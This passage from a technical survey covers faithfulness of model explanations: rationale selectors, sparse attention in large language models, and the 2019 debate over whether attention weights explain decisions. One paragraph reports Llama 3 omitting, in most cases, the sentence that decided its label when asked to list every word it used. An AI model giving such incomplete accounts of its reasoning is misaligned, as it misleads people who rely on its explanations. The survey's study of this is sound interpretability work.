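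They compared FRESH with their own version of Lei and colleagues' method and with a model that read everything. The scores below are averages of F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, for the better variant of each method:

| Dataset and task | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST: sentiment of sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
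| AGNews: topic of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference: results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movies: sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC: whether an answer is true | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Separate training was also more stable. On SST, scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across random starting points for the jointly trained method, and from 0.80 to 0.82 for FRESH.

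FRESH keeps information about discarded words from reaching the reader through contextualised representations. Its first model scores words using vectors that mix information from the whole text, but the reader receives only the words in the excerpt and computes new vectors from them. Jain and colleagues could therefore guarantee that no other words reached the reader.

The discarded text can still affect the decision by influencing which words are kept. The first model has read the full text and learned the label, so its choice of words may depend on the label, and the reader trains on those words paired with the correct labels. If the first model happened to attend to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones, the reader would learn this code even though the two models were trained separately. Jethani and colleagues made this objection to ROAR, an evaluation method that trains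 a new model on masked inputs, and it applies to FRESH as well. Separate training removes only the reward for inventing a code. Jain and colleagues acknowledged that their method, FRESH, can't readily show why it selected a particular excerpt.

High accuracy doesn't show that the discarded text had no effect on the decision. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports a FRESH reader that scored 97.1 on Yelp reviews, while the model given the full text scored 96.9. The difference is tiny and may be chance, but an excerpt can't contain more evidence than the text it came from. A reader that matches the full-text model may have received all the relevant words, or fewer of them plus a hint from the selector.

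People can usefully replace the reader network because they don't know any code the networks may have developed. Jain and colleagues showed excerpts from 100 texts per dataset to three people each and took the majority's label. For film reviews, the labels were right 92% of the time with continuous FRESH excerpts and 84% with random excerpts of the same length. For MultiRC, they were right 69% and 65% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 texts. The film review excerpts clearly contained evidence for the right label, though much of it would have been in any passage that long.

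In a similar check on the X-rays, Jethani and colleagues had two radiologists rank the four methods by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the jointly trained methods had average ranks between 2.29 and 3.57.

### Inputs that decide which other inputs matter

The discarded part of an input can still affect the decision, even when the selected part is sensible evidence. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a model predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. One input is a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury. If the result is abnormal, images of the heart are informative; if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin result to choose the right image, then pass on only the image. The part of the model that makes the prediction can infer the result from which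 image it receives, but a person looking at the highlighted image learns nothing about troponin.

REAL-X was meant to prevent this, and in Jethani and colleagues' artificial datasets it always selected the item that determined which others mattered. The jointly trained methods selected that item between 24% and 62% of the time. But REAL-X could select several items in those datasets, whereas Puli and colleagues limited it to one.

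They built images from four patches, with colours on the left and photographs of cats or dogs on the right. The label was the upper animal if the upper-left patch was blue and the lower animal if it was red. REAL-X selected the relevant animal in every image and never the colour. If the colours and animals are independent and equally common, a dog in the upper right gives the label "dog" a probability of 75%, since the lower animal determines the label half the time and is a dog half the time. Once the selector has picked the upper dog, the probability is 100%, and the extra 25 points come from the discarded colour.

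EVAL-X doesn't reliably detect this. It scored REAL-X's kind of selection above a fixed rule that always passed on the lower animal, even though the fixed rule encodes nothing. Puli and colleagues therefore added a penalty for the information that the choice itself carries about the label, and the fixed rule then had the better score.

They also looked for encoding in explanations that a language model writes. They gave Llama 3 artificial reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". Llama 3 had to label the sentiment towards the film and list the words it had used. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, although that sentence determined which adjective applied and the prompt explicitly asked for all words that did so. Unlike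 a model with hard attention, Llama 3 had the full review when it chose the label, but in both cases the selected words can depend on text that was not selected.

### Agents with restricted vision

In the Attention Agent, all the information the reader gets from the current frame comes from the selector's choice of positions. The reader receives those positions without their contents, so the decision is r(S) instead of r(S, x_S). Passing information through the selector's choice is a fault in an explanation, but the Attention Agent is designed to work this way.

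With m for the state that the agent's LSTM carries over from earlier frames, the action at time t is

action_t = r(S_t, m_{t−1})

and m_{t−1} depends on all earlier selections. A fireball that gets no patch now may have had one five frames ago, in which case the reader can still use its old position. Holding the current ten patches fixed therefore doesn't fix the action.

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier agent that used soft attention. As Tang and colleagues describe it, the agent played Atari games by querying its view of the screen several times in sequence. Its attention was "top-down", meaning that its internal state helped determine what it looked for. Tang and colleagues say it was competitive with other agents and easier to interpret. But because the attention was soft, it restricted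 the agent's input only by degree.

In Doom, the one-region version of Pinto and Tavares's agent gives its reader only the position of the rightmost monster, but that position implies that there is no monster further to the right. If one appeared there, the selector would switch to it and the reader would get different coordinates. So the empty wall to the right affects the decision even though the selector never passes it on.

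### Sparse attention in current language models

The top-2,048 rule in DeepSeek-V3.2 works like a selector and a reader inside every layer. Dilbaz and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 use the same mechanism as GLM-5. For the current token t, the indexer gives each earlier token s the score

I(t, s) = Σ_j w(t, j) · ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

where j runs over the indexer's own heads. The queries q and the weights w come from the current token, and the key k comes from the earlier one.

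At the end of a text of 131,072 tokens, roughly the maximum length in the model's training, the layer's soft attention uses only 1.6% of the tokens. But *ADIndex* (2026) points out that the indexer must score the entire preceding text separately for each token, and *IndexCache* (2026) adds that it does so again in every layer. Any earlier token can therefore change the selection, at least by outscoring another token and taking its place.

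A choice of 2,048 tokens out of 131,072 could in principle carry about 15,000 bits, enough for a code like L2X's. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the indexer is trained only to match the main model's attention, while the rest of the model is trained only to predict text, and that the prediction error is not used to adjust the indexer. Since nothing in training directly rewards the indexer for a selection that gives away the next word, a deliberate-looking code is unlikely, though the selection could still reveal something about the skipped tokens.

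Discarded input can still affect the decision through the other two routes, because lower layers have already mixed information between tokens. Suppose a contract states a price on page 3 and refers to "the agreed sum" on page 40. A layer that discards the price may still select "sum", whose vector picked up information about the price several layers earlier.

Many such detours are possible. A token can draw on 2,048 tokens in one layer, and each of those could draw on 2,048 in the layer below. Two layers could therefore connect it with up to 4.2 million tokens, 32 times as many as the text contains. Real selections overlap, so two layers reach fewer tokens than this, but DeepSeek-V3.2 has 61 layers. Later tokens can also draw on the model's own output, so once the model has written the price in its answer, they can get it from there.

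A token has no effect on the result only if no later token attends to it in any layer and attention would select the same other tokens without it, and the design guarantees neither condition.

Benchmark scores don't measure how much information returns this way. DeepSeek-AI found that an experimental version with sparse attention performed about as well as its predecessor, which attended to every token. In an independent test of reasoning over long texts, the sparse version scored four points higher. Skipping 98% of the tokens per layer evidently does little harm. That could be because the model doesn't need them, or because it gets what it needs from them indirectly. One could test this by finding a fact that all layers skip while the model writes an answer, changing the fact, and running the whole model again.

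Scoring every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers are now trying to reduce the indexer's work. Dilbaz and colleagues let a layer reuse an earlier layer's selection, and *IndexCache* also reuses selections across layers. Neighbouring layers are then more likely to skip the same tokens, but each token between a skipped token and the current one still has its own selection and can pass on information from the tokens it attended to.

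*AttentionIndex* (2026) uses an inverted-file index, which sorts keys into groups so that a search needs to look only at the most promising groups. It calls the original procedure "exhaustive selection" and measures a faster method by the share of the originally selected tokens that the method also finds. With this index, the indexer might not score a given token, but the token has still been sorted into a group and has already passed through the lower layers.

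### When the restriction holds

The simplest way to exclude part of an input is to delete it by a fixed rule before the input reaches the model. If a program keeps the first 500 words of every document and deletes the rest, S is the same for every document with at least 500 words, so it can't convey information about what a particular document says. The decision depends on those 500 words alone, because none of the model's vectors are computed from the deleted text. Puli and colleagues use a fixed selection as their simplest example of a selection that doesn't encode.

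The rule can pick different positions for different inputs, as long as changes to the discarded part can never change the choice. "Keep everything up to the first full stop" meets this condition, because nothing after the full stop can affect where the excerpt ends. "Keep the longest sentence" fails it, although it is just as simple and involves no neural network. Lengthening a discarded sentence could make it the longest, which would change the excerpt. An agent could meet the condition by using only the patches it has already received to choose where to look next.

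Puli and colleagues' definition is weaker than this because it allows discarded items to change the selection, provided that the selection then gives no further information about the label. That is reasonable for judging whether a highlight conceals evidence, but it isn't enough to guarantee that an item had no effect on a decision.

If the model has a memory, the deletion has to cover everything that goes into that memory. Blacking out the right half of the current frame does little if the agent received all of the previous frame. In a language model, the deleted passage must also be absent from earlier turns of the conversation and from any summary that another model wrote after reading it.

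Even when part of the input is deleted, the rest may still reveal what was deleted. If a company removes the gender field from every job application before a model reads it, changing that field won't change the result. But the model may still treat men and women differently, because an applicant's first name usually indicates their gender.

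## Do attention weights track what changes a model's output?

Two 2019 studies tested text classifiers and found that attention weights only loosely track what changes a model's output. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradient and leave-one-out importance, then swapped in different weights to see whether the output would change. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased items at the attention layer and counted how many erasures it took to change the decision. The classifiers were mostly recurrent or convolutional networks with one or two layers of soft attention, as was typical at the time, and neither study tested a transformer.

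### Jain and Wallace's models and tasks

Jain and Wallace used twelve datasets. In seven, the model assigns one of two labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, baseball or hockey for a newsgroup post, and diabetes or no diabetes for a hospital discharge summary. In four, it answers questions about a text. In the last, SNLI, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Average text length ranges from 8 to 2,188 words across the datasets.

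The main model has a single attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text both forwards and backwards. For a task with two labels, it computes

output = σ(θ · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ))

where h₁ is the vector for the first word, α₁ is its attention weight, θ is a list of learned multipliers, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

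They also built a version without the LSTM, in which each word's vector depends only on that word. Comparing the two versions was one of the most informative parts of the study.

### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace compared attention with another measure of importance by ranking the words of each text by both and calculating Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are. Tau is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If attention ranks four words A, B, C, D and the gradients rank them B, A, D, C, the rankings agree on four of the six pairs, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and reversed rankings give −1.

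The gradient measure is how much the output changes when a word's vector grows or shrinks slightly while the attention weights stay fixed. The weights are fixed because the heatmap shows them, and the measure is meant to capture how much each word matters given the attention it receives.

The table gives the average tau for nine of the datasets. A range means that the average differed between texts with different predicted labels.

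| Dataset and task | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, no LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST: sentiment of sentences | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.60–0.61 |
| IMDB: sentiment of film reviews | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Tweets: side effects of drugs | 0.47–0.49 | 0.29–0.44 | 0.72–0.73 |
| 20 Newsgroups: baseball or hockey | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Diabetes: present or not | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
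| Anaemia: acute or chronic | 0.46–0.47 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.77 |
| CNN: questions about news | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| bAbI 2: questions that need two facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| SNLI: inference between sentences | 0.31–0.33 | 0.16–0.36 | 0.57–0.59 |

Even the best figures for the LSTM are modest. A tau of 0.47, as for anaemia, means that attention and the gradients rank about 73% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. For posts that the model labelled as baseball, the share is barely above half, although this classifier was very accurate (an F1 score of 0.94). Agreement was no better than chance on bAbI 2, but the model answered only 65% of those questions correctly.

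The correlation was statistically significant for every IMDB review but only about half of the SST sentences. Jain and Wallace point out that this mostly reflects length. Significance means only that the correlation isn't zero, and a weak correlation is much easier to detect in an IMDB review, which averages 179 words, than in an SST sentence, which averages 19.

Without the LSTM, attention weights agreed much more closely with the gradients on every dataset. Part of this increase arises because the gradients are computed with the attention weights held fixed. When each vector depends on a single word, that word then affects the output only through its own vector, so its gradient is proportional to its attention weight. In the LSTM, a word also influences its neighbours' vectors, so its gradient depends on their weights too. But agreement with leave-one-out importance, which doesn't keep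 the weights fixed, was also higher without the LSTM, by about 0.375 on average. The lower agreement in the LSTM therefore probably comes from treating the weight on a contextualised representation as the weight on a single word.

### Are the yardsticks to blame?

Jain and Wallace didn't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth, and they conceded that how much agreement to expect is subjective. They showed that the two measures agree better with each other than attention agrees with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average, with SNLI as the only exception. This is evidence against attention, but weaker than it seems, because both measures can assign zero importance to inputs that jointly determined the output, and tau between them rises even when they agree on this error.

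The way tau is calculated could also explain the low values. Tau counts every pair of words equally, and a 179-word review has 15,931 pairs, only 10 of which are among the top five words. Attention could identify the important words perfectly and still get a low tau because it ranks words like "of" and "the" differently from the gradients. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but argued that such noise should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, and it doesn't.

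Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, repeated the comparison on SST and IMDB with their own code and got somewhat lower correlations, with tau between 0.17 and 0.32. They then trained models with sparse attention, which gives many words a weight of exactly zero, and compared only the words with non-zero weights. Tau rose to between 0.72 and 0.91 with the kind of scoring that Bahdanau and colleagues used. With dot-product scoring, as in transformers, it was between 0.44 and 0.65 on IMDB and only 0.01 to 0.26 on SST.

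So irrelevant words can hide good agreement at the top of the ranking, at least in some models. But for ordinary soft attention, looking only at the top words didn't improve agreement much. With the first kind of scoring, Neely and Schouten got values between 0.26 and 0.42.

### Shuffled weights and substituted weights

In their second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace changed a trained model's attention weights directly. They left the word vectors unchanged and reran only the final layer.

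The simplest test was to randomly shuffle each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and take the median change in the output. In many texts one word had a very large weight, but a typical shuffle, which moved that weight to a random word, made little difference to the output.

They also used an optimiser to search for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the change in output within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference in weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when two sets give all their weight to entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights close to that maximum. Finding such weights was only slightly harder when the original attention was concentrated on one word.

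The main example is the hostile film review whose heatmap highlights "waste". The model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The search found weights that highlight "was" instead, and the output is still 0.01. A reader shown the second heatmap would conclude that the model classified the review as negative because of the word "was". Shuffling the weights of this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006, so the weights that the search found were not unusual in leaving the output almost unchanged.

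Jain and Wallace concluded that one can't say the model made its prediction because it attended to particular words. They also admitted that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the substituted weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter developed this objection in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019).

The one clear exception was when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes. Shuffling the weights then changed the output a lot, and the search couldn't find very different weights that gave the same result. When the model predicted no diabetes, the search found such weights easily. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in a discharge summary are near-certain signs of diabetes, and that the prediction fails if the model doesn't attend to them.

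### Why different weights can give the same output

The formula for the classifier explains both the rule and the exception. The final layer multiplies the average vector by θ, and multiplying an average by θ gives the same result as multiplying each vector first and then averaging. Each word therefore has a single score, s = θ · h, and the output depends only on the weighted sum of these scores:

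output = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ)

(These scores measure evidence for the positive label and are separate from the scores that produce the attention weights.)

Suppose a text has three words with scores of 2, 2 and −1. Two very different sets of weights give the same sum:

- (0.8, 0.1, 0.1): 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7
- (0.1, 0.8, 0.1): 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7

The output is σ(1.7), or about 0.85, either way. Any other division of 0.9 between the first two words would also give 1.7.

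The scores don't have to be equal for this to happen. With scores of 3, 1 and −1, the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) both give 1.6. The weights of an n-word text can change without changing the output as long as they still sum to 1 and give the same weighted sum of scores. These two equations leave n − 2 independent directions in which the weights can move until one of them reaches zero. For an IMDB review of average length, there are 177 such directions.

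The search is also easier because the sigmoid is nearly flat for confident predictions. An output of 0.01 corresponds to a sum of about −4.6, and any sum below about −3.9 gives an output within 0.01 of it. An LSTM can make the search easier too, because it spreads information along the text, which can make the scores of different words similar. If every vector in the hostile review encodes that the review is negative, every word has a strongly negative score, and moving attention between words hardly changes the output. That would explain why shuffling had so little effect.

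In the diabetes case, the scores are probably very unequal. Suppose the decisive word has a score of 5 and a weight of 0.9, and all the other words have scores of 0. The weighted sum is then 4.5 and the output is 0.989. To keep the output within 0.01 of that, the decisive word needs a weight of at least 0.77, so the heatmap can't change much. A summary that doesn't mention diabetes has no such high-scoring word, so its weights can change freely with little effect on the output.

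The existence of alternative weights therefore follows from the arithmetic of this kind of classifier, and it would be surprising if the search had usually failed. The finding that random shuffles so often had little effect is more informative, because it depends on the scores these models had learned.

### Erasing items at the attention layer

Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that attention identifies the important vectors among those the attention layer receives, rather than the important words of the text. They set the weight of one or more vectors to zero, scaled up the remaining weights so that they again summed to 1, and ran the final layer. Without the rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero, and the final layer would get inputs unlike any in its training.

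Serrano and Smith used four datasets. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted ratings, on a five- or ten-step scale, for reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The main models were hierarchical attention networks, which average the words of each sentence and then average the sentences. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, so in these models an erased item is a whole sentence. The other models had a single attention layer over all the words.

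The first test compared the item with the largest weight to one picked at random. Erasing the top item nearly always changed the output probabilities more than erasing the random one, and in most exceptions the two weights were almost equal. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the top item's weight was 0.4 larger.

The effect on the decision was even smaller. In the main models with recurrent encoders, the predicted label stayed the same in 84 to 90% of cases, whether the top item or the random one was erased. In another 8 to 12%, erasing the top item changed the label but erasing the random one did not. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models usually attend over ten or fewer sentences.

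Kadem and Zheng summarise the study differently, writing that removing tokens with little attention sometimes caused "catastrophic failures". The single-item results don't support such strong wording, because when only one of the two erasures changed the decision, it was usually the erasure of the item with the most attention.

### How many items must go before the decision changes?

In their second test, Serrano and Smith erased items one after another, from highest attention weight to lowest, until the decision changed. A good ranking should put the decisive items first, so that few erasures are needed. They repeated the test with a random order and with an order based on gradients. These gradients measure how the decision responds to a small change in an item's attention weight, while Jain and Wallace's measure how it responds to a small change in a word.

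In a classifier with two labels, that gradient is proportional to the item's score s. An example shows why it can do better than attention. Three sentences have scores of 0.1, 2 and −3 and attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The classifier's output is "positive" if the weighted sum of the scores is above zero.

| Erased | Remaining weights | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.36 | positive |
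| first sentence (most attention) | –, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75 | positive |
| first and second sentences | –, –, 1 | −3 | negative |
| second sentence only (largest gradient) | 0.857, –, 0.143 | −0.34 | negative |

Erasing sentences in order of attention weight takes two erasures to change the model's output, while erasing them in order of gradient takes one, because the first sentence gets the most attention but contains almost no evidence.

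Serrano and Smith tested 16 models with recurrent or convolutional encoders. They left out texts with only one item to erase and those where the decision never changed, even after they had erased everything. In ten of the models, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the test cases. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. The attention order usually needed fewer erasures than a random order, so the weights contain some information about importance.

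The gradient order has an advantage in this test because it is calculated from the decision to be overturned. Attention weights have no sign, so an item with a large weight can count against the decision, and erasing that item first strengthens the decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better under a broader definition, in which an item is important if it pushes the model towards any label.

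A result in their appendix also favours attention. Of the 24 models, which include eight without an encoder, 14 changed their decision less often when the top item in the gradient ranking was erased than when the top item in the attention ranking was. The gradient ranking does better than attention when several items must be erased. Ranking items by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight, which in the two-label case gives the item's contribution to the sum, beat attention in every model, even when only the first item was erased.

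In the models with one attention layer over all the words, the decision often did not change until a large share of several hundred words had been removed, whatever the order. It changed much sooner with convolutional encoders, where a word's vector contains information from only two neighbours on each side, and soonest with no encoder. In the models without an encoder, ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for the model without an LSTM and suggests that recurrent encoders spread evidence from a few words over many vectors.

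Researchers still use erasure to defend attention heatmaps. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that attends to the sentences of a legal case, and supports the model's explanations by removing the most-attended sentences and checking how the predictions change. A change would show that those sentences mattered as a group. Serrano and Smith's comparison suggests that other rankings should be tested too, since removing a smaller group of sentences might have the same effect.

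### When several words provide the same evidence

Redundant evidence makes all of these results harder to interpret. Serrano and Smith give the example of a question about sport in which several sentences each reveal the topic. Suppose there are three such sentences, each with a score of 3, and the attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The weighted sum is 3, and it stays 3 if we shuffle the weights, or if we erase the sentence with the largest weight and rescale the other two weights to 0.5 each.

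The first sentence supplied 2.4 of the 3 points, as its weight of 0.8 suggests, even though the attention weights look meaningless by these tests. The heatmap therefore correctly shows where the model got its evidence. But its one bright sentence is misleading as a guide to what the decision depended on, because the decision did not depend on any single sentence.

Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined because it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *Representation in large language models* (2025) raises the same problem for experiments that remove parts of a language model. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) adds that redundancy is very common in neural networks and that finding such causes may require searching over sets of components instead of single ones.

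Serrano and Smith's second test does erase sets, but redundancy affects it too. Changing the topic of the sports question requires erasing all three sentences. An attention layer that took most of its evidence from one of them may have given the other two very little weight, perhaps less than it gave to some irrelevant sentence. The attention order then erases those two late and needs more erasures than the gradient order to change the decision, even though the low weights correctly showed that the model had hardly used them. The test measures how well a ranking predicts which erasures would overturn the decision. That is a reasonable thing to want from an explanation, but it differs from how well the ranking shows what the model used to make the decision originally.

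Redundancy can also lower the correlations, because leave-one-out importance ranks equivalent words among the irrelevant ones, however much attention they received.

Two kinds of redundancy could explain the film review result. The reviewer also wonders whether to leave or go to sleep, so the text may contain enough evidence without "waste". Alternatively, "waste" may be decisive, and the LSTM may have copied information from it into the vector at "was". Jain and Wallace kept the vectors fixed when they moved the attention, so any such copy would have remained. Deleting "waste" from the text, recomputing the vectors and keeping most of the attention on "was" would help distinguish these explanations. If the output stayed near 0.01, the rest of the review was enough. If it rose sharply, the second heatmap had highlighted "was" even though the model relied on "waste".

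## Do the 2019 experiments rule out attention as an explanation?

The 2019 experiments show that attention weights don't automatically explain a classifier's decisions, but they don't settle whether a particular classifier's weights do. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued for this reading later the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing. Their reply concerns the substituted weights, such as those that moved the highlight in the hostile film review from "waste" to "was".

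### Two objections to the substituted weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention weights aren't separate from the model that computes them. A classifier learns to compute its weights while it learns everything else, and people read the heatmap because they assume the model learned to attend to the words it highlights. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights and searched for substitutes separately for each text, so they didn't show that any one model would produce the substituted weights across a whole dataset.

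This is a good reason not to treat the "was" heatmap as a rival explanation, since the classifier never computed it. The objection is weaker against the shuffling results. If random weights barely change the output, that insensitivity is a property of the trained final layer and the vectors it receives, regardless of where the weights come from.

Their other objection was that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. Many sets of weights may give the same output, but the model used only one of them. In the same way, a shop could take £500 through many combinations of sales, and its receipts would still show which sales it made. This comparison works for the vectors that the attention layer averages but less well for words, because when the model puts weight on the vector at "was", it may be using information from "waste".

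### Does the classifier need its attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed four tests, and ran them on Jain and Wallace's two-label tasks with the same kind of LSTM classifier. One test retrains the classifier with equal weights on all the words. If it does just as well, the task never required learned attention. These are the F1 scores:

| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
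| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets from their other tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case. Dropping the news datasets removes some of the evidence against attention, but it doesn't make heatmaps of news articles more trustworthy. One of the two was 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found some of the weakest agreement with gradients.

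The test also doesn't show that the original classifier ignored its own weights, because the one that manages without learned attention is a different classifier, trained with equal weights. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) separated the two cases by imposing equal weights either throughout training and use, or only on a finished model that had trained with learned attention. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

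| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights in training and use | Equal weights in use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News: topic | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| IMDB: sentiment | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| Yelp: rating | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| SNLI: inference between sentences | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| Multi30k: translation (BLEU) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |

On IMDB and Yelp, a network trained without attention does almost as well as one trained with it, but a network trained with attention loses about six points if attention is then removed. The six-point loss is the relevant figure for explaining a finished model. On AG News, neither training without attention nor removing it afterward makes much difference, so dropping that dataset was reasonable by either test.

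### One text or two

Vashishth and colleagues argued from these figures that when the input is a single text, attention is only a gate, a component that scales each vector up or down. In their view, the weights in such tasks don't reflect the model's reasoning. In tasks with two texts, the weights on one text depend on the other, so the gate description no longer fits.

Calling the layer a gate doesn't settle whether its weights explain anything, because they still determine how much of each vector enters the average. The large drop on SNLI also follows from the model's design. The classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence can influence the result only by changing the weights. When the weights are all equal, the classifier has no information about the second sentence and can't judge whether it follows from the first. Its score of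 33.9% is about what guessing among three labels would give. The drop proves that the classifier needs the information in the weights, but not that the words with the largest weights are the reason for the label.

Translation is better evidence for the importance of attention. With equal weights, the part of the network that produces the translation still receives an average of the whole source sentence. But a network trained this way scored 10.4 points lower, so focusing on different words at different times is clearly useful in translation.

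Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. The samples contained 100 texts with their original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. For IMDB, people judged the top three words under the original weights relevant 84% of the time. The classifier was right about 91% of the texts with original weights and 84% of those with shuffled weights, so it could usually answer correctly without giving the largest weights to words that looked relevant. On bAbI, a set of artificial questions about short stories, accuracy was 98% with the original weights and 24% with shuffled weights.

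So the 2019 results on single texts may understate how much attention matters on other tasks. Their findings about how well attention ranks words may still hold there. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention agreed with gradients about as weakly on SNLI, where each input has two texts, as on SST, where each has one.

### The same model trained again

To find out how much attention weights vary when nobody tries to make them differ, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The weights barely changed from seed to seed on SST, but they changed a great deal for patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace's very different weights for those patients are therefore less surprising than they look.

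Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, saw the same variation as a reason for caution. They trained classifiers with ten seeds and compared the items that each classifier ranked as most important. On average, 40 to 60% of these items differed between seeds, although accuracy usually varied by only a point or two. As in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test, SST was among the most stable datasets and Diabetes among the least.

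Madhyastha and Jain held that the factors behind a decision should be roughly the same whatever the seed. That would be desirable, but a heatmap that changes with the seed can still be faithful. If a review contains both "dull" and "tedious", a classifier may learn to rely on "dull" with one seed and "tedious" with another, and the two different heatmaps would both be correct. The variation does limit what people can infer from a heatmap. If a hospital's classifier highlights different words after retraining, the hospital can't use either heatmap as evidence about which words generally indicate diabetes.

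Madhyastha and Jain found similar instability in two alternatives to attention, gradient importance and LIME. LIME alters a text many times and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs.

### A whole model with different attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter then met their own objection by training complete models to attend elsewhere. Each adversary, as they called such a model, learned to minimise

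difference from the original's predictions − λ × difference from the original's attention

where λ sets how strongly training rewards a difference in attention. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this has to produce one attention component that works for every text.

On all four datasets, at suitable values of λ, the adversaries matched the original F1 scores, and their predicted probabilities differed from the originals by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average. But their attention weights differed from the originals by a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that this should concern anyone who looks to attention for the one true explanation of a decision.

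Wiegreffe and Pinter also said that Jain and Wallace's experiments considerably exaggerate how easily attention can be manipulated. In the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's full results include a more extreme IMDB adversary with a divergence of 0.615 and an F1 score of 0.905, slightly above the original's 0.902. For film reviews, at least, a real model can attend to very different words and be just as accurate. On Diabetes, raising the divergence to 0.646 lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690, which fits Jain and Wallace's finding that some diabetes diagnoses depend on a few decisive words.

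### Can the weights guide a simpler model?

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the highlighted words are informative in themselves. They replaced the LSTM with a small network that processes each word separately, so no word's vector contains information about its neighbours. They then made this network use weights from another source, both in training and in use. If those weights pick out informative words, the simple model should do well.

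| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple model's own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, though only slightly on SST. This is good evidence that ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary weights. But the LSTM computes its weights after reading the whole text, so some of the advantage may come from information about the label that the simple model could infer from the pattern of the weights, as it can from a selector's choice of words.

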